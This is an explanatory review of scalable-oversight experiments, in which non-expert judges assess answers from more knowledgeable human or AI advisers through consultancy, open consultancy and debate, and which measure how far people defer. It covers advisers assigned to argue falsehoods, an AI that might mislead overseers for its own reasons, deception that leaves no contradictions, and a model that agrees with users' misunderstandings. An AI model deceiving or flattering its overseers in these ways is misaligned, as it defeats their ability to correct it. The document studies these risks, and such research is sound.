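# Evidence on whether non-experts can judge arguments from more knowledgeable AI systems

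## The problem and how it is tested

People who use or supervise AI systems increasingly have to judge claims they could not have worked out themselves. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how people can supervise a system that outperforms them at a task. Since 2022, they have run a series of experiments in which a person must decide whether a claim is true when the adviser arguing for it, human or AI, knows more than the person does.

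Suppose an electricity company asks an AI system to review its plan to replace the control software of its grid. The AI is corrigible, meaning that its developers built it to accept correction and to leave final decisions to its overseers, the people responsible for directing it. It reports that the new software will cause a large blackout within two years. Its reasons depend on a simulation of thousands of interacting components, and no engineer at the company can follow them. The AI takes no further action, and the overseers decide whether to replace the software.

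If the warning is true and the overseers dismiss it, they gain nothing from the AI's superior knowledge. If it is false, whether through an honest mistake or because the AI has its own reasons to want the plan stopped, overseers who heed it give up a good plan. People who cannot follow the AI's reasons might adopt a fixed rule. But heeding every warning in effect hands the decision to the AI, and people were given the last word because the AI may be wrong. If they ignore every warning, they get no benefit from its advice. Their judgment adds something only if they heed true warnings more often than false ones.

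### Sandwiching

Experimenters cannot measure that skill with the grid operator's warning, because nobody will know whether the warning was true until the blackout happens or does not. They therefore choose questions whose correct answer, the ground truth, they already know, and recruit judges who do not know it. Ajeya Cotra proposed this general design in 2021 and called it "sandwiching". Bowman, Hyun and colleagues turned it into a procedure in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022).

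The test uses an AI that is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts must get reliable work out of the AI without any help from experts, including anything experts have written. The experts grade the result only at the end. Cotra's example was whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. Clinicians would then check the advice. The aim is to find a method that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt, since in real use no expert will be there to grade them. If such a method keeps passing these tests, there is some reason to trust it where no human expert exists.

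Bowman and colleagues simplified the design for their own experiment. They used multiple-choice questions with an existing answer key in place of the experts, and participants could only talk to the AI, not retrain it. The answer key makes scoring easy and exact, but it also limits the experiments to questions with short, undisputed answers, which excludes forecasts about a power grid.

### Three ways to create a knowledge gap

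Experimenters have to ensure that the judge knows less than the adviser, and they most often do this by hiding a text from the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested giving the adviser information that the judge cannot see in *AI safety via debate*, when AI systems were still weaker than people at most tasks. The adviser's extra knowledge would stand in for better reasoning. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used science-fiction stories about 28,000 characters long, which the advisers had read but the judge had not. In each round, advisers could show the judge short passages, which the software verified as genuine, totalling at most 1.8% of an average story.

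The judge here lacks access to the story. Any fluent reader could answer the question if given it and half an hour, and the certified passages give the judge reliable evidence to reason from. The grid engineers, by contrast, could have the whole simulation and understand no more than before. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) object to relying on hidden texts because they expect the gap between people and very capable AI to include mathematical and logical reasoning as well as information.

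Experimenters can also ask about a field the judge does not know. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote questions on ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know much about, such as supersonic airliners, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. This design has no hidden document, and so no certified passages, which puts the judge closer to the overseers' position. But judges arrive with beliefs, some of them correct, and the knowledge gap between judge and adviser is hard to quantify. As evidence of the gap, Carro and colleagues cite their recruitment of non-experts and the AI models' benchmark rankings, and they call this measure limited. Human experts also settled these facts long ago, and a judge could learn many of them in an afternoon.

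The remaining method is to choose judges with less skill. The judge and adviser see the same problem, such as a piece of code or a proof, but the adviser is better at it. This comes closest to the warning case and is the hardest to arrange with people. Bowman and colleagues gave their judges only five minutes for questions on a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Even so, one of the five participants beat the AI's best score unaided, and the researchers left that person's results out. Kenton and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using weaker AI models as judges on mathematics, coding and logic. Both approaches have limits, because a time limit makes judges rush without making them less skilled, and AI judges may not share the habits of trust and suspicion that make human judges worth studying.

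### Consultancy, open consultancy and debate

A question that Carro and colleagues describe can help explain the three main test formats. Was the supersonic aircraft involved in an accident in 2000 on a commercial flight or a test flight? The correct answer is a commercial flight, because the aircraft was an Air France Concorde. A judge who believes supersonic airliners never got past the experimental stage will find "test flight" quite plausible.

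In consultancy, the judge hears from one adviser, who is randomly assigned an answer to defend. Half the time the adviser argues for the true answer, "commercial flight", and otherwise it argues as persuasively as it can for "test flight", knowing that this is false. This even split gave the judge the same starting odds as in a debate. The judge may ask questions before choosing an answer. Michael and colleagues introduced the format as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training AI models on people's ratings of their outputs. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training rewards answers that merely sound true.

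In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it thinks is correct. An adviser that knows about Concorde will say "commercial flight", and the judge meets a false claim only when the adviser is mistaken or chooses to mislead. A warning from a corrigible AI has this form, because a single adviser presents its own conclusion. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) trace the term to Roger, whose 2024 version was harder for the judge because he wanted the adviser to be trained with rewards for convincing. Recchia and colleagues, like Kenton and colleagues, left out that training, so their advisers had not practised persuading their judges.

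In debate, two advisers argue before the same judge, one for "commercial flight" and the other for "test flight", and each can attack the other's arguments. In Michael and colleagues' version, both advisers wrote their opening statements without seeing the other's, then took turns. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Liars tend to take longer to write their statements, so the judge saw new statements only after both advisers had submitted theirs, to keep the timing from revealing who was lying.

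The original proposal, by Irving and colleagues, differed in letting each adviser choose its answer, so both could choose the true one. For experiments, they recommended assigning one adviser to lie. If the honest side wins against every liar, an AI trained to win has reason to be honest.

### The claim behind debate

The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." For example, the adviser arguing for "test flight" may claim that no supersonic airliner ever carried paying passengers. Its opponent can then name the airlines and routes. The first adviser has to explain these away in a manner that fits everything else the judge knows, and each new false claim gives the opponent something else to attack. An adviser that can predict this does better by telling the truth from the start.

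They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much computation they need. A judge who works alone and can carry out only short calculations can solve the problems in the class P. With one adviser who supplies a solution, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, the class NP. With two opposing advisers who argue perfectly over many rounds, the judge can settle anything in PSPACE. Mathematicians believe this class is far larger, and it includes finding the winner of a long board game under perfect play.

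Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can do this. One adviser states how many primes there are below a large number and how many are in each half of the range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the opponent says which. The adviser then has to split that half in the same way. For a range of about a million numbers, twenty such steps leave a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

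The argument works only if the advisers miss nothing, the last step is simple enough to check, and the judge gets that step right. Irving and colleagues doubted whether people and real questions would always meet these conditions. They imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics new to the judge, and asked whether people can reliably check a logical step containing words they do not understand. They added that good arguments often depend on concepts that the judge lacks and that nobody knows how to reduce to mechanical steps. If the blackout forecast depends on such concepts, a second AI might not help the engineers. Irving and colleagues would accept an admission that the question cannot be settled, but thought a successful lie could be disastrous. They did expect that, if the hypothesis holds, one adviser would warn of the bad consequences of an answer the other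 had proposed.

The only formal experiment in the 2018 paper used a small image classifier as the judge, so it did not test whether this holds for human judges. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) called for psychologists and other social scientists to test that. AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the advisers as well. They guessed that debate would help judges above some threshold of ability reach correct answers far beyond what they could manage alone, but would magnify the biases of judges below it. They did not know which side of the threshold people are on.

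Irving and Askell also listed what a fair test requires. The experimenter must know the answer but the judge must not, and the false answer must be plausible. The judge must be able to check some facts, because argument alone cannot settle how a coin landed if the judge never sees it. Human liars must not give themselves away by hesitation or tone of voice, because an AI would not. They must also be good at lying, because beating people who have never practised it is weak evidence that honest advisers would beat an AI trained to win.

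### Measuring the judge

Accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends up with the right answer, means little without a comparison. The obvious one is the unaided baseline, the accuracy of judges who have heard no adviser. With two possible answers, guessing scores 50%. Michael and colleagues' judges started near 50%, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Carro and colleagues asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the unaided baseline is easy to beat when the text is hidden from the judge, because the adviser provides new information as well as arguments.

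Calibration is the match between how confident judges are and how often they are right. Bowman and colleagues sorted answers into five levels of stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the levels. For example, answers given with 42% confidence and right 39% of the time count as an error of three percentage points. Michael and colleagues instead scored judges by the logarithm (base 2) of the probability they had given to the true answer. A judge who says 90% loses 0.15 points if right and 3.3 if wrong, and judges cannot expect to gain by misreporting their confidence under this rule. Good calibration does not require good judgement. Someone who accepts every claim from an adviser who is right 75% of the time, and always reports 75% confidence, is perfectly calibrated without evaluating any of the claims.

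The deference baseline is the score a judge would get by always accepting the adviser's answer, which equals how often the adviser is right. Recchia and colleagues chose questions that a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, so their baseline was 75%. In consultancy, the baseline is 50%, the same as guessing at random.

A little algebra shows what this does to comparisons between experiments. Let *p* be the share of the adviser's claims that are right, *a* the share of right claims that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong claims that the judge accepts, which is the rate of false acceptance. With two possible answers, rejecting a wrong claim means choosing the right one, so

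accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*).

The table applies the formula to three invented judges.

| Judge | Open consultancy, adviser right 75% of the time | Consultancy, adviser right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every claim | 75% | 50% |
| Accepts 80% of right claims and 60% of wrong ones | 70% | 60% |
| Accepts 95% of right claims and 60% of wrong ones | 81% | 68% |

The judge in the middle row looks moderately useful in consultancy, scoring ten points above a judge who always defers to the adviser. In open consultancy, the same judge with the same habits scores five points below that baseline. Real judges may also change their habits between formats, because they may know how often the adviser is wrong and because an AI told to defend a falsehood may argue differently from one that is honestly mistaken.

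High accuracy can also mislead. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a hypothetical procedure where the AI picks its answer and the judge always believes it. If the AI is truthful, this procedure would score higher than nearly any form of oversight, even though it involves no oversight. They propose measuring how much an adviser gains by arguing for the truth, calculated as the logarithm of the judge's belief in a true claim minus the logarithm of the judge's belief in a false one. A judge who believes true claims with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.6 scores about 0.29, while a judge who believes every claim scores zero regardless of how good the adviser is.

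A judge does better than deference only by rejecting more wrong claims than right ones, which means (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) must exceed *p* × (1 − *a*). In consultancy, any ability to tell true from false is enough. Outside consultancy, the share of wrong claims the judge must catch rises steeply as advisers become more accurate. If a judge wrongly rejects one right claim in twenty and the adviser is right 75% of the time, the judge must catch more than 15% of the wrong claims to do better than deference. With an adviser who is right 90% of the time, the judge must catch more than 45%, and at 95%, more than 95%. If the adviser is right more than about 95% of the time, this judge would be right more often by always deferring, but would then accept every false claim the adviser made.

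## One adviser and no opponent: how far people defer

People who consult an AI system usually hear from it alone, as in open consultancy. Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in this form in 2022. People who chatted with an unreliable AI model answered more questions correctly than either they or the model did alone.

### Chatting with an unreliable model

The adviser was an Anthropic chat model with 52 billion parameters, weak by present standards. Judges used it on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY is the set of story questions that judges had five minutes to answer. Each judge answered 100 questions with the model's help, then another 100 alone. They could ask the model anything and restart the conversation at any time.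 After each question the researchers revealed the correct answer, so that judges could find out which ways of questioning worked. Real overseers would get no such feedback, but these judges learned little from it, and their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the task.

On the exam questions, judges scored 57% alone and 75% when working with the model. The model alone scored 57% when simply asked for an answer, and 66% when it reasoned step by step 20 times and the researchers kept the reasoning that an automatic scorer rated best. On the stories, judges scored 49% alone and 77% with the model, while the model alone scored 59% or 67%, depending on the method. In both tasks, judges working with the model beat the deference baseline by about ten points, even when that baseline is the model's higher score.

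Judges also became more confident, and on the exam questions their confidence rose more than their accuracy. It averaged 54% without the model and 80% with it, so judges went from slightly underrating their accuracy to overrating it. Bowman and colleagues also pooled the four judges' answers, giving more weight to confident ones. Pooled answers with the highest possible confidence, 99%, were right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. Some judges had accepted plausible false claims that they could not check. The researchers concluded that the method was not reliable enough for high-stakes use. Their figures also come from only eight people, after they excluded the best unaided performer on each task.

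The judges said that on the exam questions, they asked the model for individual facts and definitions before asking for an overall answer, so that a wrong answer would not sway them early. They also put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, restarting in between, and watched for contradictions. They came to trust its facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On the stories, they said they asked the model for a quotation that supported its answer, then looked for it in the text. Bowman and colleagues thought that such questioning had helped the judges do better than the model.

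### Answering what they already knew

Recchia and colleagues tested this explanation on the original transcripts. If questioning had helped, one might expect longer conversations to end in correct answers more often, but on the exam questions they did so less often. Judges sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern in a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model. They suggest that judges may have followed a simple strategy of answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said.

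A judge using this strategy could come close to the 75% that the real judges scored with the model, without evaluating any arguments. Suppose a judge knows 43% of the answers and guesses among the four options on the rest. This judge scores about 57% alone, as the real judges did. If the judge accepts the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model gets 57% of those questions right, the score rises to about 76%. The close match is partly luck, since the model was probably weaker on the questions people found hard, and people are sometimes wrong about what they know.

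This way of beating the model stops working as models improve. The judge's advantage over the model equals the share of answers the judge knows multiplied by the share the model gets wrong. For this judge, the advantage is about 18 percentage points when the model is right 57% of the time, 4 points at 90%, and less than half a point at 99%. It would probably shrink faster in practice, because a better model would also correctly answer more of the questions its judges can answer. A grid engineer who knows the voltage of a power line can overrule an AI that gets it wrong, but such knowledge does not help with a simulation that no engineer understands.

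The transcripts do not prove that judges used this strategy. Judges probably talked longer about questions they found difficult, and would have got more of those wrong however they questioned the model. The explanation also fails for the stories, where conversation length had no detectable relation to accuracy. Judges there had no time to read the whole text, so they could not have known the answers in advance, but they could check the model by searching the text for its quotations.

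### Questions outside the judges' knowledge

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that judges would know little about. For their first experiment, they recruited 192 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each judge answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For the Lojban question, judges had to pick the grammatical sentence from two, and the researchers had made the ungrammatical one by shuffling the words of a correct sentence.

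The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, an older model than the GPT-4 version used in the second experiment. The researchers tested it on every question beforehand and gave each judge four questions, exactly three of which it had answered correctly. They told judges that the assistant was right most of the time but not always, and passed on the questioning strategies that Bowman's judges had recommended. Judges could not look anything up. They gave a probability for each answer before and after the conversation, and typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

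Conversations with the model raised judges' accuracy from 55% to 71%. The model was right 75% of the time when the researchers asked it directly, so judges would have done better by accepting all of those answers. Recchia and colleagues had predicted that judges with the model's help would be more accurate than the model alone, but the judges did significantly worse.

The researchers also measured how far each judge moved toward the model's original answer in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% is log-odds of zero, and 75%, or odds of three to one, is about 1.10. On average, judges moved toward the model's answer by 1.51 when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. A judge who started at 50% and moved by these amounts would end at about 82% for a right answer and about 69% for a wrong one.

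Someone who knew only that the adviser was right 75% of the time should move by 1.10 on every question. The judges moved further than this toward right answers and less far toward wrong ones, so they must have had some information about which answers were right. That information was seldom enough to change their decision, because a judge who gives a wrong answer a 69% probability still chooses it. Across all questions the average movement was 1.33, which takes someone from 50% to 79%. The judges therefore trusted the adviser slightly too much, although nobody had told them its exact accuracy.

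The published counts also allow an estimate of how often judges accepted right and wrong answers. Each of the 192 judges saw one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly, fewer than the half expected from guessing. For overall accuracy to be 71%, judges must have accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and 62% of its wrong ones. These rates are close to those of the hypothetical judge in the previous section, who accepted 80% and 60%. Compared with always deferring, judges gained about nine percentage points of accuracy by rejecting wrong answers but lost about thirteen by rejecting right ones.

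Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which the judge was right and the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the judge had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the correct answer from several replies, or done both. In another 20, the model had given the correct answer during the conversation and kept to it, so the judge had no error to detect. The other 12 included judges who learned nothing useful, four who seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and one who already knew the answer. By this count, about one judge in five overcame the model's error through questioning.

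Even that success depended on GPT-3.5 contradicting itself when it was wrong, which a careful judge could take as a sign that its answer was unreliable. As Recchia and colleagues point out, an adviser that deceives competently would leave no such sign, and neither would one that is mistaken but consistent. The grid company's AI might have made one bad assumption about how customers use electricity and applied it throughout its simulation. It could then answer every question the engineers asked without contradicting itself.

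Low effort may explain part of the result, since participants worked online and spent only minutes on each question. Recchia and colleagues told half of them that they could earn a £6 bonus if GPT-3.5 became more accurate by imitating how they questioned it. Knowing about the bonus made no detectable difference, but the reward was small and indirect, so this is little evidence about people whose jobs depend on being right. In the second experiment, the researchers gave better-paid judges about 20 minutes to research each question online, which is a different kind of help from longer questioning.

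### Reading the case for each answer

Before the conversation, half of the judges also read two short arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer. The researchers warned them that at least one argument must contain a mistake and that both might. Earlier psychological research had found that people favour their existing beliefs less when they explicitly consider the alternative. Recchia and colleagues hoped that reading an argument for each answer would make judges less inclined to assume that the model was right.

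Judges who had read the arguments deferred less, moving toward the model's original answer by 1.07 log-odds on average, compared with 1.60 for judges who had not. They were also more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, with no detectable loss of accuracy on the ones it had got right. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the other group, but the difference was not significant. Only the group without the arguments did significantly worse than the 75% baseline.

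The improvement on the model's errors is promising, because those are the cases where an overseer's judgment matters most. It is less certain than the other results, since the researchers had not planned that comparison. They had planned to test whether the arguments would widen the gap between how far judges moved toward right answers and how far they moved toward wrong ones, and found no significant effect. Judges may simply have become warier of the model in general. That would help them when the model was wrong and would normally make their judgments worse when it was right, but an experiment of this size could have missed a drop of a few points.

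Judges who read the arguments also had worse Brier scores, 0.376 compared with 0.329. A Brier score averages the squared gap between the probabilities people give and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. Recchia and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's success rate. The two groups were about equally accurate, but judges without the arguments were more confident in the model, which was right three times out of four, so their confidence usually improved their scores. The same confidence would have worsened their scores with an adviser that was wrong more often.

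### When people add to the AI and when they subtract from it

The gap between judges and model in this experiment fits a much larger body of research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision.

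To compare such different tasks, they expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

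Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. People working with the AI did worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews, which they were poor at, but better than it at identifying birds, which they were good at. The table compares these results with those of the two chat experiments, using the model's best score for Bowman and colleagues.

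| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (Bowman and colleagues) | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Timed story questions (Bowman and colleagues) | 49% | 67% | 77% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues) | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The hotel reviews and the law, medicine and Lojban questions gave almost the same figures. People alone scored slightly above chance, and people with a better adviser scored lower than the adviser alone. Bowman's judges are an exception to this average pattern, because with help from a model stronger than they were, they scored higher than the model alone. Unlike the other weak judges, they knew some exam answers that the model did not, and they had a story they could search. Overseers who cannot follow a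 warning have neither resource, at least for the part of the argument they do not understand.

Results varied widely between experiments in the 2024 review, and most of the AI systems it covered were not chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore repeated the review for generative AI, which produces text or images. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. But the pattern matches the earlier review, which covered almost entirely different studies.

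Most of these results compare people who have an AI's help with people who do not, and those with help can do better simply by deferring to an AI that is better at the task than they are. The same problem affects evidence on explanations. In the 2024 review, whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference, but in the 2026 review, people gained more over working alone when it did. The explanations may have helped them understand the answers, or only made them more willing to accept answers that were usually right.

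### Judging medical answers

In medicine, people already rely on an adviser that knows more than they do. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. One patient had asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said it would not, and that the usual treatment is to drain the air from around a collapsed lung. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to.

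Four doctors assessed the AI's replies, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. They recruited 300 members of the public, 100 for each of three experiments. Every participant saw ten questions, each with one reply, from a pool split equally between doctors' replies, high-accuracy AI replies and low-accuracy ones. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each reply and were right about half the time.

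The second experiment came closest to testing judgment. Without knowing the source, participants said whether each reply was valid. They accepted 95% of the high-accuracy AI replies, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' replies. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to follow the advice if they were the patient. The averages were 4.00 for high-accuracy AI replies, 3.85 for low-accuracy ones and 3.68 for doctors' replies, and did not differ significantly. Participants found both kinds of AI reply easier to understand than the doctors' replies, which may have made the AI replies seem more valid.

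These participants accepted a larger share of poor answers than the judges who questioned GPT-3.5, but the two figures measure different things, because a low-accuracy reply was not necessarily false. The category included replies that most of the doctors had marked "maybe". The doctors also knew that an AI had written the replies. Shekar and colleagues had three of them rate the HealthTap replies too, and these three scored the AI's replies as less accurate. Six other doctors, who did not know the source of any reply, saw no significant difference. Some of the AI's replies may therefore have been better than their label, in which case the public was less mistaken than the 87% suggests.

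Shekar and colleagues published the work in *NEJM AI* as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). They expect the same problem with newer models, which can also give confident wrong answers. Better models make fewer such errors, but the remaining ones may be harder for a layperson to notice, and an experiment with GPT-3 can't show which effect is larger. Real patients also know their own symptoms and have more at stake than someone reading a stranger's question online.

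### Missing an error and missing an answer

Participants in the medical experiment could only accept or reject a finished reply. In a conversation, people can also fail to get a correct answer that the AI could have given. For example, a patient might leave out a key symptom and receive good advice for a different illness. Such a patient needs help describing the problem, whereas someone who believes a false answer needs a way to detect errors.

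The chat experiments test two skills together, getting good answers from a model and evaluating them. Bowman's model scored nine points higher on the exam questions when the researchers changed how they asked, without a human judge. The judges used similar methods, such as asking for each step of the reasoning, and Bowman and colleagues thought these had led the model to argue for the correct answer more often. The judges may therefore have succeeded partly by getting better answers, which they could then accept without evaluating them.

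The most effective questioner in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues seems to have worked in this way. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 examples of each judge's conversations to imitate and tested it on 72 new questions. It normally answered 75% of these correctly, but reached 84.9% when the examples came from one judge whose conversations were unusually long. The researchers attribute the improvement to the model reconsidering its first answer when it had more steps to reason in, rather than to any special skill the judge had at evaluating its claims.

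In 20 conversations, GPT-3.5 abandoned its original error. Counting these as rejections of a wrong answer makes the judges look more discerning than they were. If the model kept to its error in all the other conversations, judges rejected it in only 52 of those 172, or 30%. A cleaner test of whether people detect errors would set the adviser's answer before the judge sees it and not let it change.

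When an AI gives an unprompted warning, its overseers already have its conclusion and mainly need to detect whether it is wrong. Questioning the AI could still do harm. Bowman's judges found that their model readily accepted corrections, which helped when they had spotted a real mistake, but it sometimes also agreed with their misunderstandings. An engineer who wrongly doubted a true blackout warning might lead such a model to withdraw it, then take the withdrawal as evidence that the grid was safe.

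## Two opposing advisers when the judge cannot see the source text

A second adviser who must argue for the opposite answer might expose errors that a judge would miss when hearing only one adviser. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers ran four experiments to test whether this helps human judges answer questions about stories.

### One question from story to verdict

The questions came from QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection that Bowman and colleagues had also used. Its texts average about 5,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. People who had read a whole text wrote the questions about it. Human readers scored 93.5%, but under a tight time limit they could answer only half of the questions, so skimming or searching for a keyword often fails.

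Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly and most readers with 45 seconds got wrong. They cut the four answer options to the correct one and the wrong one that readers found most tempting.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes one QuALITY question with its arguments. A man named Kane and his companions are trapped on an alien ship, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is delivering the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them. With these arguments, a debate in Michael and colleagues' format would go as follows.

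1. Both advisers read the story. The judge reads only the question and the two answers, and gives each answer a probability.
2. The advisers write opening statements of up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes. The adviser for "masters" quotes the ship begging Kane not to hurt himself, because its masters would be displeased. The adviser for "bounty hunters" quotes the same plea and argues that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged.
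3. Software compares each quote with the story and highlights it for the judge if it matches word for word.
4. The advisers answer each other. One points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes the ship's promise that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. The other replies that the ship is a trap, and quotes a phrase about rabbits in a snare.
5. The judge can ask questions and revises the probabilities, then either stops or pays a small penalty for another round.

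The software confirms that every quote in this exchange appears in the story, including those that support the wrong answer, but the judge has to decide whether each quote means what the adviser claims. No quote can prove that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but the judge can infer it because the other adviser would surely have quoted any mention of them. A judge with only one adviser cannot draw that conclusion.

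### Adding arguments to quotes

In the earliest of the four experiments, the advisers did not respond to each other. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotes. Each time a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right or 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

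The judges were 194 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. They could open the whole story, but only for 90 seconds. In one condition they had only the story. In another they also saw the quotes for both answers, and in a third they saw the story, the quotes and the arguments.

Judges did better with the quotes, but adding the arguments did not help further. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and was the one that people who had read the whole story found most tempting. On these questions, judges scored 68% with the story alone, 73% with the quotes, and 72% with the quotes and arguments. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had come to mistrust the arguments and had ignored them. Their accuracy did not differ detectably from that of judges who used the arguments.

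Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments may have failed because the writers worked independently, so neither argument exposed the flaws in the other. They tested this six months later in the two-turn experiment. New writers read the existing arguments and replied to them, and could add further quotes. The judges were 16 freelancers, the more accurate half of 32 who had taken part in a pilot. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain.

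The replies did not help either. When the payments made it worth answering at 60% certainty, judges who saw the story, quotes, arguments and replies were right 72% of the time and wrong 21%, compared with 75% and 17% for judges who saw only the story and quotes. The researchers then changed the payments so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were 75% sure. Both groups were then right on about 83% of the questions they answered. Neither comparison showed a significant effect of the arguments.

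Poor writing does not seem to explain this. Parrish and colleagues gave a sample of the arguments an average rating above 7 out of 10, and found that at least 85% of the replies addressed the argument they were meant to answer. They suspected that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were unsuitable because a writer could make a reasonable case for either answer.

### Student debaters against GPT-4

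In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges never saw the story, so they could not rely on their own reading. The participants were 12 students from New York University's debating team, six members of the research team and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument. They took turns as advisers and judges.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two formats were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 25 experiments (*p* = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed less of the story, 3.5% compared with 5.8%. Some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers, so the researchers estimated that even a judge who had read everything would score about 92.5%.

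In consultancy, dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time. If exactly half of the consultancies were dishonest, judges must have accepted about 88% of the right answers. Michael's judges rejected 60% of wrong answers, while the people who questioned GPT-3.5 about law, medicine and Lojban rejected only 38%. Michael's judges had certified quotes and months of practice, and they knew their adviser would be lying half the time. If they accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from an adviser that chose its own answers, and that adviser was right more than about 83% of the time, they would do better by always accepting its answer.

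Debate also improved the judges' probability estimates. On Michael and colleagues' logarithmic score, which also deducted 0.05 for each extra round, a judge who said 50% and stopped at once would get −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Even without the deductions, judges in consultancies would have scored about the same as someone who always said 50%, because they were sometimes very confident in wrong answers. Judges in debates were also overconfident when they were nearly certain. Answers they gave at least a 95% probability were right 88% of the time.

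The researchers then replaced the human advisers with OpenAI's GPT-4, keeping human judges. Accuracy was 78% in 87 debates and 80% in 76 consultancies, which was not a significant difference. When GPT-4 was the only adviser, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer but only 74% if it defended the right one, because it lied poorly. Judges who caught it lying knew which answer to reject, but they could be left in doubt when it was honest. GPT-4 also quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human advisers did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted.

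The advantage for human debate is fairly fragile. Debates began in February 2023, but the team introduced consultancy only in June, after participants had practised debating for months. Some judges also took part more often than others. The advantage was still statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between judges, but only just (*p* = 0.0487).

### Debate between AI models

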